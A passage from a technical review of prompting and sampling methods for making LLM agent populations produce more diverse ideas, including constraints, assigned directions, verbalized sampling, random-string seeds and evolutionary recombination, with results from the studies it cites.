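Fixation matters more for an agent that works on a project for days with the persona in its prompt than for one that proposes a single idea. Removing the persona once the agent has chosen a direction might keep the starting points varied without narrowing the later work, but these experiments kept the persona in place for the whole session.

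## Assigning constraints and directions, and withholding task details

A persona changes who the agent is supposed to be but not its task. An operator can also change what the agent knows about the task by adding a requirement, assigning each agent part of the problem, or withholding details until the agent has an idea.

### Random constraints

A constraint is a requirement on all of an agent's ideas, such as that they fold flat. It rules out some ideas, unlike a persona, which makes some more likely. A constraint helps most when it rules out the idea the model would otherwise produce most often.

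The earlier model proposes four directions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A constraint that excludes the favorite leaves the other three equally likely, so a single agent goes from 2.6 effective directions to 3. If every agent has this constraint, the population never tries the favorite, which may be a good direction. If only half of them have it, the pool has 3.9 effective directions. The benefit depends on what the constraint excludes, since one that excludes the three rarer directions leaves only the favorite.

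*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested the effect of adding constraints to its usual task, generating ideas for cheap products for college students. GPT-4o ran in 20 sessions, each with a different constraint. One constraint required the product to fit in an envelope when folded, and another required it to work without electricity or batteries. Diversity rose from 0.679 to 0.735, compared with 0.773 for human ideas.

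The researchers then compared five lists of constraints, from mild to impossible. The last column uses the persona test's scale, on which lower numbers mean more diversity. Without a constraint, the figure was about 0.100.

| Constraints | Examples | Similarity above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Comes in more than one color | 0.053 |
| Practical | Stackable, recharges over USB-C | 0.082 |
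| Demanding | Edible or food-safe, costs under $2 to make | 0.044 |
| Extreme | Works at the summit of Everest, fits in a walnut shell | 0.018 |
| Surreal | Runs on happiness, made of solidified moonlight | 0.040 |

Of all the lists, the extreme constraints, which are hard to meet but physically possible, produced the most diverse ideas. The gap in diversity between these and human ideas was small but statistically significant. The surreal constraints produced about as much diversity as the demanding ones.

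A likely reason is that an impossible constraint doesn't exclude any particular ideas. No product runs on happiness, so a model can propose almost anything and claim that it does. But a product that fits in a walnut shell can't be a desk organizer or a water bottle, so the model has to give up many of its usual ideas.

The practical constraints did worse than the mild ones, perhaps because they were close to what the model already tends to propose. Stackable products and products that recharge over USB-C resemble its usual dorm gadgets. An operator could first collect some unconstrained ideas and then choose constraints that most of them fail.

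*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* didn't study research ideas, and its test measured the diversity of ideas but not their quality. Constraints for research agents might forbid labeled data or require that an experiment run on a laptop, which would exclude many common machine learning proposals.

### Changing the brief for everyone

Constraints widen the pool only if different agents get different ones. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) changed the brief in the same way for every model, and its results suggest why the difference matters.

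They wrote 81 short briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity in a university. They made six more versions of each brief by adding an adjective that was traditional, atypical or surprising for the subject, and either positive or negative. With the original briefs, this gave 567 tasks. Five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, answered each task under 25 prompts, most of them based on methods people use to come up with ideas, such as brainstorming.

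The paper measures an idea's novelty as its distance from the nearest idea the model gave for the original brief under two plain prompts. Rarity is the distance from the nearest idea the same model gave under any of the 25 prompts. Surprising adjectives raised both scores, and negative ones raised them most, but the ideas within each list became less diverse.

Part of the novelty gain comes from how novelty is measured. Adding an adjective to the brief changes the question, so the answers will move away from answers to the original question even if the model is no more inventive. This objection applies less to the rarity score, which compares ideas for the same version of the brief.

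The fall in diversity is also uncertain. The main text defines diversity as the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a list, but the appendix defines it as the distance from each idea to its nearest neighbor. Longer lists tend to score lower under the appendix's definition, and the adjectives changed how many ideas the models gave.

Short prompts that asked for ideas outside the usual categories did better than most of the elaborate methods. The best short prompt raised average rarity from about 0.24 under the plain prompts to 0.29, and diversity within lists from about 0.43 to 0.46. Its lists were about as long as those from one of the plain prompts. Carichon and colleagues suspect that explicit requests for wild or unconventional ideas matter more than the steps of a method.

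Ideas from different models were still similar. The most frequent keywords were similar for all five models and leaned heavily towards digital technology. The paper has no human answers to the same briefs, so it can't show how unusual this similarity is, the same problem as in the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*.

The result makes sense because every model got the same adjective. Their ideas could all move in the same direction without becoming more different from each other. A better test of adjectives as seeds would give each agent a different one and measure the diversity of the whole pool.

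### Asking for an answer that stands out

The easiest change to the task is to tell every agent to avoid what the others will probably propose. Ibrahim and colleagues tested such an instruction with three models on 12 tasks covering short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 outputs per task.

The ordinary prompt called for a novel and appropriate response. The stand-out version added an instruction to make it different from other responses that might be generated for the same task. The model doesn't see those responses, so it has to guess what they would be.

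The instruction raised mean pairwise distance by 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for GPT-5.4. Outputs from the ordinary prompt were roughly 0.36 apart on average. Automatic quality scores also rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and token use rose by only about 10%.

These gains are modest, probably because every agent gets the same instruction and has the same idea of what is typical. The instruction doesn't specify an alternative, so if all the agents avoid the most obvious answer, many will choose the next most obvious one.

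### Five directions from one planning call

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a method that does tell each agent where to go. Before generating any outputs, they gave the model the task and asked it to name five directions that valid responses could take. The planning prompt asked the model to:

- think of questions that would divide the possible responses into groups of roughly equal size
- turn the best of these distinctions into five broad directions
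- leave out directions that differ only in wording, tone or format
- leave out directions that name a particular answer

The model returned a name, a description and a short instruction for each direction. The researchers then made 150 requests, 30 for each direction. No request included any earlier output, so they could all run at the same time.

Splitting the outputs evenly across directions keeps a model's most common idea from dominating. A model asked for unusual uses of a shoe might normally suggest some kind of container most of the time. If containers are one of five directions, they get 30 of the 150 outputs.

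The researchers compared this method with four others that first generate 150 responses and then show some of them to the model as examples to move away from. In one of these, the model sees only its own earlier response. In two others, it also sees responses from one or two other agents. In the last, every request includes the same three responses, chosen to represent the whole set.

The table shows the gain in mean pairwise distance over the ordinary prompt. The last two rows also include the stand-out instruction.

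| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-out instruction alone | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Five directions | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Best method that shows other agents' responses | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from the directions, since adding the stand-out instruction contributed only 0.025 to 0.04. The directions did clearly better than the best alternative for Claude and about as well as it for the other two models.

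Results on other measures were more mixed. The directions gave the largest gain in region entropy across the full set of 150, but showing agents one another's responses gave larger gains in nearest-neighbor distance and spanning-tree dispersion. We would expect this, since a plan spreads outputs across broad regions but does not separate outputs within the same region.

The researchers also counted how many outputs each method needed to match the region entropy of 150 ordinary ones. The average was 7.4 with the directions and the stand-out instruction together, and about 7 when agents saw their own or other agents' responses. It was 17.9 with the stand-out instruction alone, although some of the resampled sets never reached the target. Showing every agent the same three examples was again much less effective, with an average of 23.6.

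The case for assigning directions is stronger when token use is counted. On GPT-5.4, assigning directions used 1.61 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt, while showing each agent two other agents' responses used 3.71 times as many. With the tokens needed to produce 150 outputs by showing responses, an operator could produce about 345 by assigning directions.

This advantage would probably matter less in research. A slogan is a few words long, so reading earlier slogans accounts for much of the token use. A research agent may spend far more tokens on its experiments than on its proposal, so an operator could generate every proposal twice without adding much to the total. Directions would still have the practical advantage that agents don't need to wait for one another.

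### The limits of a plan written by the model

The same model writes the five directions and later follows them, so the method spreads out the model's prior but adds nothing to it. If the model doesn't generate a direction when it writes the plan, no agent is assigned that direction. The plan may make these missing directions rarer, because an agent that would have proposed one by chance now has to work on something else.

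The planning call also ran at temperature 0, which leaves almost no randomness, so two operators who use the same model and prompt will get nearly the same plan. Their populations will then divide up the same research directions.

With five seeds, the effective number of directions can also be at most five times the number found within each seed. That may be enough for 150 slogans but not for a thousand research agents. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only five directions and an even split, so it isn't clear how well a model can write a plan with 50 directions.

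Assigned directions widened the range of research ideas in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, but the pool of ideas that Claude wrote for Wen and colleagues was skewed towards a few approaches. An even split across approaches would reduce this skew but wouldn't add the missing directions. An operator could add those from a list written by people, or have a different model write each part of the plan.

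### Withholding task details

Xu and colleagues remove information from the prompt, whereas the other methods in this section add to it. They reason that a detailed task description leads every agent to the standard approaches. They call the method blind variation, after a psychological theory in which people first produce ideas without knowing which will work and then keep the good ones.

Each of their agents first reads a short context that leaves out some details of the task, searches the scientific literature, and chooses one paper and one mechanism from it that might be useful. The agent then reads the complete task and writes a program based on that mechanism.

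For example, one task is to rank genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. In a context with little information, the task is to rank features of samples on a two-dimensional grid by how much of their variation is organized across the grid, with no mention of genes or tissue. A fuller context names the field and the problem, so a model can easily recall the standard methods.

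To measure how much a context reveals, the researchers tested how much easier it makes the full description to predict. I is the context, S is the full description, and P is the probability that a language model gives to the text of S:

info(I) = log₂ P(S | I) − log₂ P(S)

A context contains 10 bits of information about the task if reading it makes the full description 1,024 times as probable. The researchers averaged this measure over three small open-weight models. The context without genes scored 11.2 bits, and the one that named the problem scored 22.2 bits. Estimates from ten models agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.91.

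The experiment covered 12 tasks in biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience, each scored automatically. Claude Opus 5 wrote four contexts for each task. Five models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then produced 112 proposals for each task and context.

As the information increased from 0 to 140 bits, originality and non-obviousness (a model's rating of how hard it would have been to predict that the idea would work) fell substantially. Proposals in the top 1% for measured performance also generally became less common.

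### How much comes from withholding

Xu and colleagues also compared blind variation with other prompts. In the plain baseline, an agent searches for the papers it considers most helpful. In cross-domain search, it must search other fields, and in analogical reasoning, it looks for papers about problems with a similar structure. A final condition uses the blind-variation prompt but includes the full task description.

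The experiment scores originality on a logarithmic scale. A model sorts the n proposals into groups that express the same idea, and each proposal in a group of size g gets this score:

originality = 1 − log g / log n

A proposal that nobody else made scores 1. The average score equals the entropy of the ideas divided by log n, so the effective number of ideas is n raised to the power of the average score. The second column of this table gives that number for n = 112. The values are approximate because the published scores are averages over many tasks.

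| Method | Originality | Effective ideas out of 112 | Non-obviousness | Top utility | Top creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind variation, limited information | 0.955 | 91 | 0.713 | 0.571 | 0.530 |
| Blind variation, full information | 0.926 | 79 | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.462 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.914 | 75 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.429 |
| Cross-domain search | 0.871 | 61 | 0.263 | 0.531 | 0.369 |
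| Plain baseline | 0.598 | 17 | 0.104 | 0.530 | 0.117 |

Utility is a program's improvement over a reference score, divided by the largest improvement any program achieved on that task. Creativity is the product of originality, utility and non-obviousness. The last two columns average only the top 1% of proposals, about one in each set of 112.

Withholding information accounts for only a small part of the gain in originality. The same prompt with the full task description raised the effective number of ideas from 17 to 79, and withholding raised it further to 91. The prompt also names a scientific field from which the agent must choose a paper, and asks it to transplant a single mechanism. If the field varies between proposals, it works like an assigned direction and may account for much of the increase to 79.

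The effective numbers for blind variation may also be too high. Five researchers checked 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with the model on 84% of the pairs it had grouped together, but thought that 27% of the pairs it had separated expressed the same idea.

Moreover, the model judged one-sentence descriptions of the mechanisms rather than the code. One program for detecting anomalies, written by the complete system, which also includes a learned screening step, borrowed a theory of superconductors in which mismatched particles form pairs. In the code, this became a way of combining two anomaly scores that often disagree. So two agents could borrow from very different fields and still write programs that do much the same thing.

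The evidence for non-obviousness is better. Researchers who didn't know which method had produced each proposal rated successful blind-variation proposals 3.64 out of 5 for non-obviousness, compared with 2.97 for analogical reasoning.

### Are unusual ideas more useful?

Xu and colleagues support their method with a mathematical result, which assumes that each possible idea has a fixed score a for how strongly it is associated with the task. An agent then chooses idea i with this probability:

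p(i) = exp(λ × a(i)) / Σ exp(λ × a(j)), over all ideas j

Here λ is the strength of the task's influence, and we assume that more information never lowers it. Suppose three ideas have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With λ = 0, all three are equally likely. With λ = 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is equivalent to 2.3 effective ideas. With λ = 2, the effective number falls to 1.6.

This shows that originality can't rise with information, but the assumption nearly implies that conclusion by itself. In practice, extra detail could also change the scores themselves. A description that mentions an unusual property of the data might prompt ideas that a vague summary would not.

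The result also implies that more information lowers the expected utility of the best proposal, but only if the more useful ideas are less strongly associated with the task. The comparison of prompts gives little support for that premise. Top utility was between 0.508 and 0.531 in the four conditions other than limited information, even though the effective number of ideas ranged from 17 to 79. If the unusual ideas had been better, the more varied conditions should have found better programs.

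Limited information reached 0.571, and the fall in top proposals as information increased also suggests that giving less information helped. But the standard errors are about 0.04, so the lead over the other conditions could be due to chance. The large differences in creativity come mainly from originality and non-obviousness, and they aren't evidence that the programs worked better. It is safer to conclude that withholding details made the ideas more varied without making the best ones worse.

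Giving a model less information can make its text less original. In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), small language models wrote less novel text from an empty or neutral prompt than when they continued 1,000-token passages, especially when the outputs were short.

That experiment measured ordinary writing, and each passage came from a different document, so the passages could act as seeds that varied the output. An empty prompt is the same for every run and leaves the model with only its prior. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that a shared set of papers narrowed the range of ideas and different sets widened it.

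It therefore seems better to withhold the details that all agents in a population would share and give each agent something different instead, such as a field to search. The choice of field may matter too. In a sample of 20,000 proposals, those based on mathematics papers were 1.33 times as likely as average to be among the most creative 1%, and those based on biology or medicine papers were 1.25 times as likely as average to be among the most useful 1%.

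Xu and colleagues didn't test limited information with the plain search prompt, so their results don't show whether withholding task details works without an assigned field. Their tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a program can score each proposal and a poor idea wastes few resources. An agent that chooses a month-long experiment from a vague description could waste far more.

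## Asking the model for a distribution, and adding random strings

Papers, personas and constraints give each agent different information, but an operator can also give every agent the same information and change only how the model picks its answer. In verbalized sampling, the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and the operator draws one. In String Seed of Thought, the model writes a random string and uses it to make its choices. Neither method adds ideas, so both rely on the model being able to produce more ideas than it usually does.

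### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

To turn a base model into a chat model, developers first train it on example answers. They then have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to this second stage, because people favor familiar answers as well as good ones, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

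If raters have this bias, the reward for an answer y has two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is the true quality of the answer, p(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. Training looks for new probabilities, p_new, that earn a high average reward without moving far from the base model. It therefore maximizes:

average of r(y) under p_new − β × KL(p_new, p)

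KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for that distance. This problem has a standard solution, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Substituting the two-part reward adds a factor of exp((α/β) log p(y)), which equals p(y)^(α/β). It combines with the p(y) already in the formula:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

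The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is positive, this power is greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

For example, suppose the base model gives four equally good ideas probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is 0.57. The exponent is 2 if β is 0.57, and 4 if β is 0.19, which is a weaker penalty.

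| Exponent | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C | Idea D | Effective ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2.1 |

Idea A starts out four times as likely as idea D. With an exponent of 4, it is 256 times as likely.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same rating for correctness, so the researchers could check whether people found the more typical one more helpful, and they did. The estimate of α was 0.57 with base probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time, though in one of these the ratings came from GPT-4, not people.

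This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that it is strong enough to cause the collapse. The researchers measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as a weight of 0.0057 on the total, so the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent.

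Their own experiments also point to a second cause, training on example answers. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On a poetry task, its base model had a diversity of 45.4%. With an ordinary request, diversity fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before any training on preferences.

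### One answer, a list, or a list with probabilities

A collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked, but the form of the request determines what that response looks like. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prompt:

- A request for one joke gets the most typical joke.
- A request for five jokes gets the most typical list of five, which are at least different from one another.
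- A request for five jokes with probabilities gets a typical description of how jokes are distributed, which may resemble the base model's distribution.

The prompt asks for five responses, each with a text and a probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. Another version asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10. At five responses per call, an operator who needs 30 answers makes six calls instead of 30. The researchers noticed that quality drops when the list is too long, which is a reason not to ask for all 30 in one call.

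Models seem to describe distributions better than they sample from them. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 US states were close to each name's relative frequency in a large collection of training text. Ordinary requests to name a state, however, kept producing the same few, such as California and Texas.

Newer work finds the same pattern. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive science experiments, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the distribution of people's answers. On text-based experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 for the model's stated distribution and 0.29 for ten separate runs. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models are also more accurate on behavioral science tasks when they state a distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026)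 traces the gap to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

A population of agents may not need an accurate distribution, though. In the example above, drawing ideas with the base model's probabilities gives 3.6 effective ideas, while assigning the same four ideas evenly among the agents gives 4. The probabilities help an operator imitate the base model, but an operator who wants coverage could ignore them. Asking for them would still be useful if it led the model to list more unusual answers.

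### Results in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes, giving 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. On Tulu 3, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary request.

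The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, and their answers lost less quality. Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt increased diversity further.

The researchers also asked people to rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
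|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list alone provided over 90% of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to have mattered for stories.

Another test measured whether the variety was useful for training. Two models wrote 1,000 competition math problems with each kind of prompt, and the researchers trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 30.6% on math tests when trained on problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with problems from plain lists, and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling. In this test, asking for a plain list was enough to get about two thirds of verbalized sampling's gain over single requests.

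### Asking for a plain list

Liu and colleagues, whose router picks a model for each question, found no consistent benefit from asking the model for probabilities. They compared their usual prompt, which tells the model to list all the answers it can think of, with a version that also asks for probabilities, on 92 questions with many good answers. They then repeated the comparison with the instructions where Zhang and colleagues had put theirs, in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's request.

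The table shows diversity coverage, the score for variety and quality described earlier, after 200 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Plain list, system prompt | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| List with probabilities, system prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities lowered coverage when the request was in the ordinary prompt and raised it slightly when it was in the system prompt. Asking for a plain list in the ordinary prompt gave the highest coverage for both models. On 23 easier questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as the days of the week, asking for probabilities raised coverage after 50 answers by 1.3 percentage points for Llama and lowered it by 5.5 for GPT-4o.

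The two papers are compatible, because Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer, while Zhang and colleagues asked for five at a time. Llama 8B is also small, and smaller models gained less in the original experiments. But an operator who already asks for long lists has little reason to expect that asking for probabilities as well will increase coverage.

The list itself probably helps because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it, which it can't do across separate sessions. When Liu and colleagues picked models at random and requested one answer at a time, only 13.7 of 50 answers were distinct, compared with 27.8 when they requested lists.

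However, the average quality rating fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers got worse further down the list. On the 92 questions, answers were about a third as long. This is a serious problem for an operator who wants finished research proposals, but less so for one who wants short titles. A model could list many titles in one call, and the operator could give each title to a separate agent to develop. This resembles the draft-and-revise prompt that Deng and colleagues tested, except that no agent would have to develop the whole list.

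### Scientific ideas and reasoning effort

The best evidence on research ideas comes from *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote over 300,000 ideas for *LiveIdeaBench* (2024), a benchmark that gives a model little more than a scientific keyword. The models ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before answering.

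Raising effort from low to high increased the average distance between ideas for the same keyword by 13% to 36%. The ideas' ratings for originality, feasibility and clarity didn't detectably change. We might expect the distance to shrink if more thinking led every run to the same best answer.

Verbalized sampling produced a similar gain with much less reasoning. At low effort, it matched or exceeded the diversity of the default prompt at high effort, with 80% to 100% fewer reasoning tokens per idea and no detectable loss of quality. Part of this saving may arise because each call returns several ideas. If a call returns five ideas instead of one, the reasoning per idea falls by 80% even when the total stays the same.

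Having models reason more also led to different ideas than varying their prompts did. For every model and embedding method tested, ideas from the two approaches had different nearest neighbors among the embeddings. A population might therefore produce a wider range of ideas by using both. Some of the difference could come from how the ideas were written, and the researchers say the main open question is how much these differences matter scientifically.

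Each keyword in this study acts as a seed, and the distances between ideas for the same keyword measure within-seed diversity. The gain could be smaller in a pool that already covers many keywords. Comparing verbalized sampling with the default prompt also doesn't separate the effect of asking for probabilities from the effect of asking for several ideas.

Agents can use verbalized sampling during a project as well as at the start. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), an agent proposes several hypotheses with probabilities before each experiment, and the system draws one. After one machine-learning model did well, the agent proposed three next steps:

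- combine it with another approach that used more of the data (probability 0.50)
- try a larger pretrained model (0.30)
- change the training objective to handle rare categories better (0.20)

All three are sensible, but most machine-learning engineers would think of them. The paper reports that verbalized sampling increased diversity, but puts more weight on the agent's habit of checking its logs and earlier attempts. From these checks, the agent learned which kinds of approach it had not tried and which promising ideas had failed only because of implementation mistakes.

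### Choosing with a random string

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to flip a coin that should land on heads 30% of the time, and repeated this ten times. GPT-4o's score implies that it answered tails every time.

The method separates the randomness from the choice. The model is prompted to write a random string and then manipulate it to arrive at an answer. The model works out the manipulation itself, and DeepSeek-R1 mostly used one of two calculations.

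The simpler method adds up the standard numerical codes of the characters, divides by the number of options and takes the remainder. Suppose the string is "k7Q" and the model has to choose among five options, numbered 0 to 4. The codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the model picks option 3.

The other calculation, which DeepSeek-R1 often used when the options had unequal odds, multiplies each code by a power of some fixed number before adding. With 31 as that number:

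107 + 55 × 31 + 81 × 31² = 79,653

The last two digits are 53. If heads should come up 30% of the time, the model can assign heads to the numbers 0 to 29 and tails to the rest, so this string gives tails.

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character independently has a 70% chance of having an even code. Using one character to flip a coin would give a 70–30 split, but the sum of three characters is even 53.2% of the time, and the sum of ten is even 50.005% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove more general versions of this result, one of which allows the characters to depend on one another. The method fails if a model uses only the first character, because any bias in that character carries over to the choice. Models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may also get the arithmetic wrong.

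On the 30–70 coin, the method reduced DeepSeek-R1's error by 98%, to about the level of a computer's random number generator. On open-ended questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.19 distinct answers out of eight with the method, compared with 4.70 when the prompt only asked for a diverse answer, 5.63 when the prompt was reworded, and 5.57 when the temperature was raised to 1.0. On a score that also counts quality, the random string and the higher temperature were about equal, at 5.92 and 6.03.

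In its written reasoning, the model usually listed some possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often wrote a template and used the string several times to fill in the parts. Filling in a template can produce combinations that the model would never have listed. Three blanks with five options each allow 125 combinations, although the model still writes the template and all the options.

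Giving the model a random string from outside also improved its choices among fixed options, though when the odds were unequal, this helped less than having the model write its own string. Random text may have much less effect when the model has no procedure for using it. This could be why random sonnets in the prompt had far smaller effects than personas or constraints in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*.

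There is little evidence yet that random strings make research ideas more diverse. The researchers who studied reasoning effort tested String Seed of Thought at low and high effort, but verbalized sampling is the only method they say matched the diversity of high effort.

### Good answers that ordinary sampling misses

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the cause of low diversity by examining the probabilities that 14 models give to each possible next token. They call a token valid if it can lead to an acceptable answer, and they found two problems.

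One problem is the shape of the distribution, which puts too much probability on a few valid tokens. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. The other problem is the order of the tokens. Many valid tokens rank below invalid ones, so the long tail of unlikely options contains a mix of both.

Typicality bias could explain the first problem, but it explains the second less naturally, because raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power doesn't change their ranking.

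The two problems explain why adjusting the sampling settings achieves so little. A higher temperature takes probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it goes to invalid ones. Cutoff rules such as min-p remove the least likely tokens, but a strict cutoff also removes valid tokens, and a loose one leaves invalid tokens in.

The losses also multiply as an answer gets longer. The researchers modeled a system whose token probabilities fall by a constant factor with each rank. If such a system almost never picks an invalid token, it loses at least about half its diversity at every point where it has more than one valid option. After ten such points, it effectively uses at most about 0.1% of the valid answers.

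To test whether models could do better, Banayeeanzade and colleagues sampled the first two tokens of each answer only from those that another model judged valid. Diversity rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. Results varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A simpler task, naming a random US state, gave clearer evidence. Llama 3.1 8B didn't choose evenly among the states, but it ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A sampler given only the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore reach every state equally often without making mistakes.

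This fits the results for lists. On questions with a fixed set of answers, Liu and colleagues found that nearly all models could list more than 90% of the answers. A model writing a list doesn't need to give every answer the same probability, because each answer it writes makes a repeat less likely.

### Ideas the model doesn't have

If a model can already produce many more ideas than it usually does, drawing them out may be enough for a small population, and it takes few resources. But US states are an easy case because the complete list appears many times in the training text, while a promising research direction may hardly appear there.

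Suppose the base model gives some direction a probability of one in 1,000. Even if verbalized sampling recovered the base distribution perfectly, a population of 100 agents would have less than a 10% chance of proposing that direction. Asking only for unlikely answers could improve the odds, but the model would still have to generate the direction itself.

Randomness has a similar limit. If 100 agents all list the same five ideas, random strings will spread the agents evenly over those five. The strings may contain hundreds of bits of entropy, but choosing among five ideas uses at most 2.3 of them (log₂ 5). Longer lists raise the limit, though ideas further down the list tend to be worse.

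Gaps in the training text are harder to fix. Models propose no-effect hypotheses even less often than people do. An operator could ask for them explicitly, but that request would be a constraint written by a person.

More reasoning doesn't replace outside material either. When Wang and colleagues turned reasoning on, the gap between pooled and within-set diversity grew from 0.077 to 0.090. An operator could combine the two approaches by giving each group of agents different papers and asking each group for one list of ideas. The papers would supply the content, and the list would keep agents in the same group from all choosing the same idea.

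## Recombining earlier ideas at random

A population that has run for a while can also use its own earlier ideas as seeds. A program picks two of them at random, and a model merges them into a new idea. For instance, a model could combine two of the earlier battery proposals, the new electrolyte and the charging software, into an electrolyte with its own charging schedule.

The procedure comes from evolutionary algorithms, which call the earlier ideas parents, the new idea a child and the merge crossover. A typical system repeats these steps:

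1. Keep an archive of ideas, each with a score.
2. Draw two or more parents from the archive.
3. Ask a model to merge them into a child.
4. Score the child, by running it if it is a program or by asking a model to judge it if it is a proposal.
5. Store the child, and drop weaker ideas if the archive is full.

The randomness comes mainly from choosing which earlier ideas to combine. An archive of 40 ideas contains 780 possible pairs, so choosing one uniformly at random supplies 9.6 bits of entropy, far more than a choice among five directions. A higher sampling temperature makes the merging more random too. Many systems also run several separate archives, called islands, which can develop differently by chance.

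The content, however, comes from the archive and the model doing the merging, not from the random draw. If the same model also wrote the archive, its prior shapes both the stored ideas and the way they are merged. *GAE* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and the similar system FunSearch leave the model's weights unchanged during a search and depend on varied prompts to explore.

Recombination works best when ideas have parts that a model can swap. Ten ideas, each with a different problem and a different method, allow 100 combinations, 90 of them new. But if every new idea is a compromise between its two parents, the population becomes less varied. For example, if ideas are points on a line and each new one falls halfway between two random parents, the variance of the population halves with every generation.

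### How fast one lineage spreads

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes the common rules for choosing parents. A uniform rule gives every idea the same chance, a greedy rule always picks the best one, and a k-elite rule draws uniformly from the top k. Systems often mix uniform draws with one of the other two.

In ShinkaEvolve, Lange and colleagues include a rule that covers the whole range. It ranks the programs by fitness and picks the one with rank r with this probability:

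p(r) = r^(−α) / Σ s^(−α), over all ranks s

In an archive of 100 programs, the best one is drawn as a parent 1% of the time when α is 0, 19% when α is 1, and 61% when α is 2.

Favoring good ideas makes sense, but their descendants can quickly fill the archive. Suppose a population has 100 ideas, and one is twice as fit as each of the others. Every generation replaces the whole population, and each child keeps the core idea and the fitness of one parent, borrowing only details from the other. If the chance of being that main parent is proportional to fitness, the odds in favor of the strong lineage double every generation:

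share after n generations = 2^n / (2^n + 99)

The table also shows a weaker preference, in which the strong idea is only 1.41 times (√2) as likely to be picked as any other.

| Generation | Uniform draw (average) | Weaker preference | Proportional to fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | 1% | 24% | 91% |
| 15 | 1% | 65% | 99.7% |

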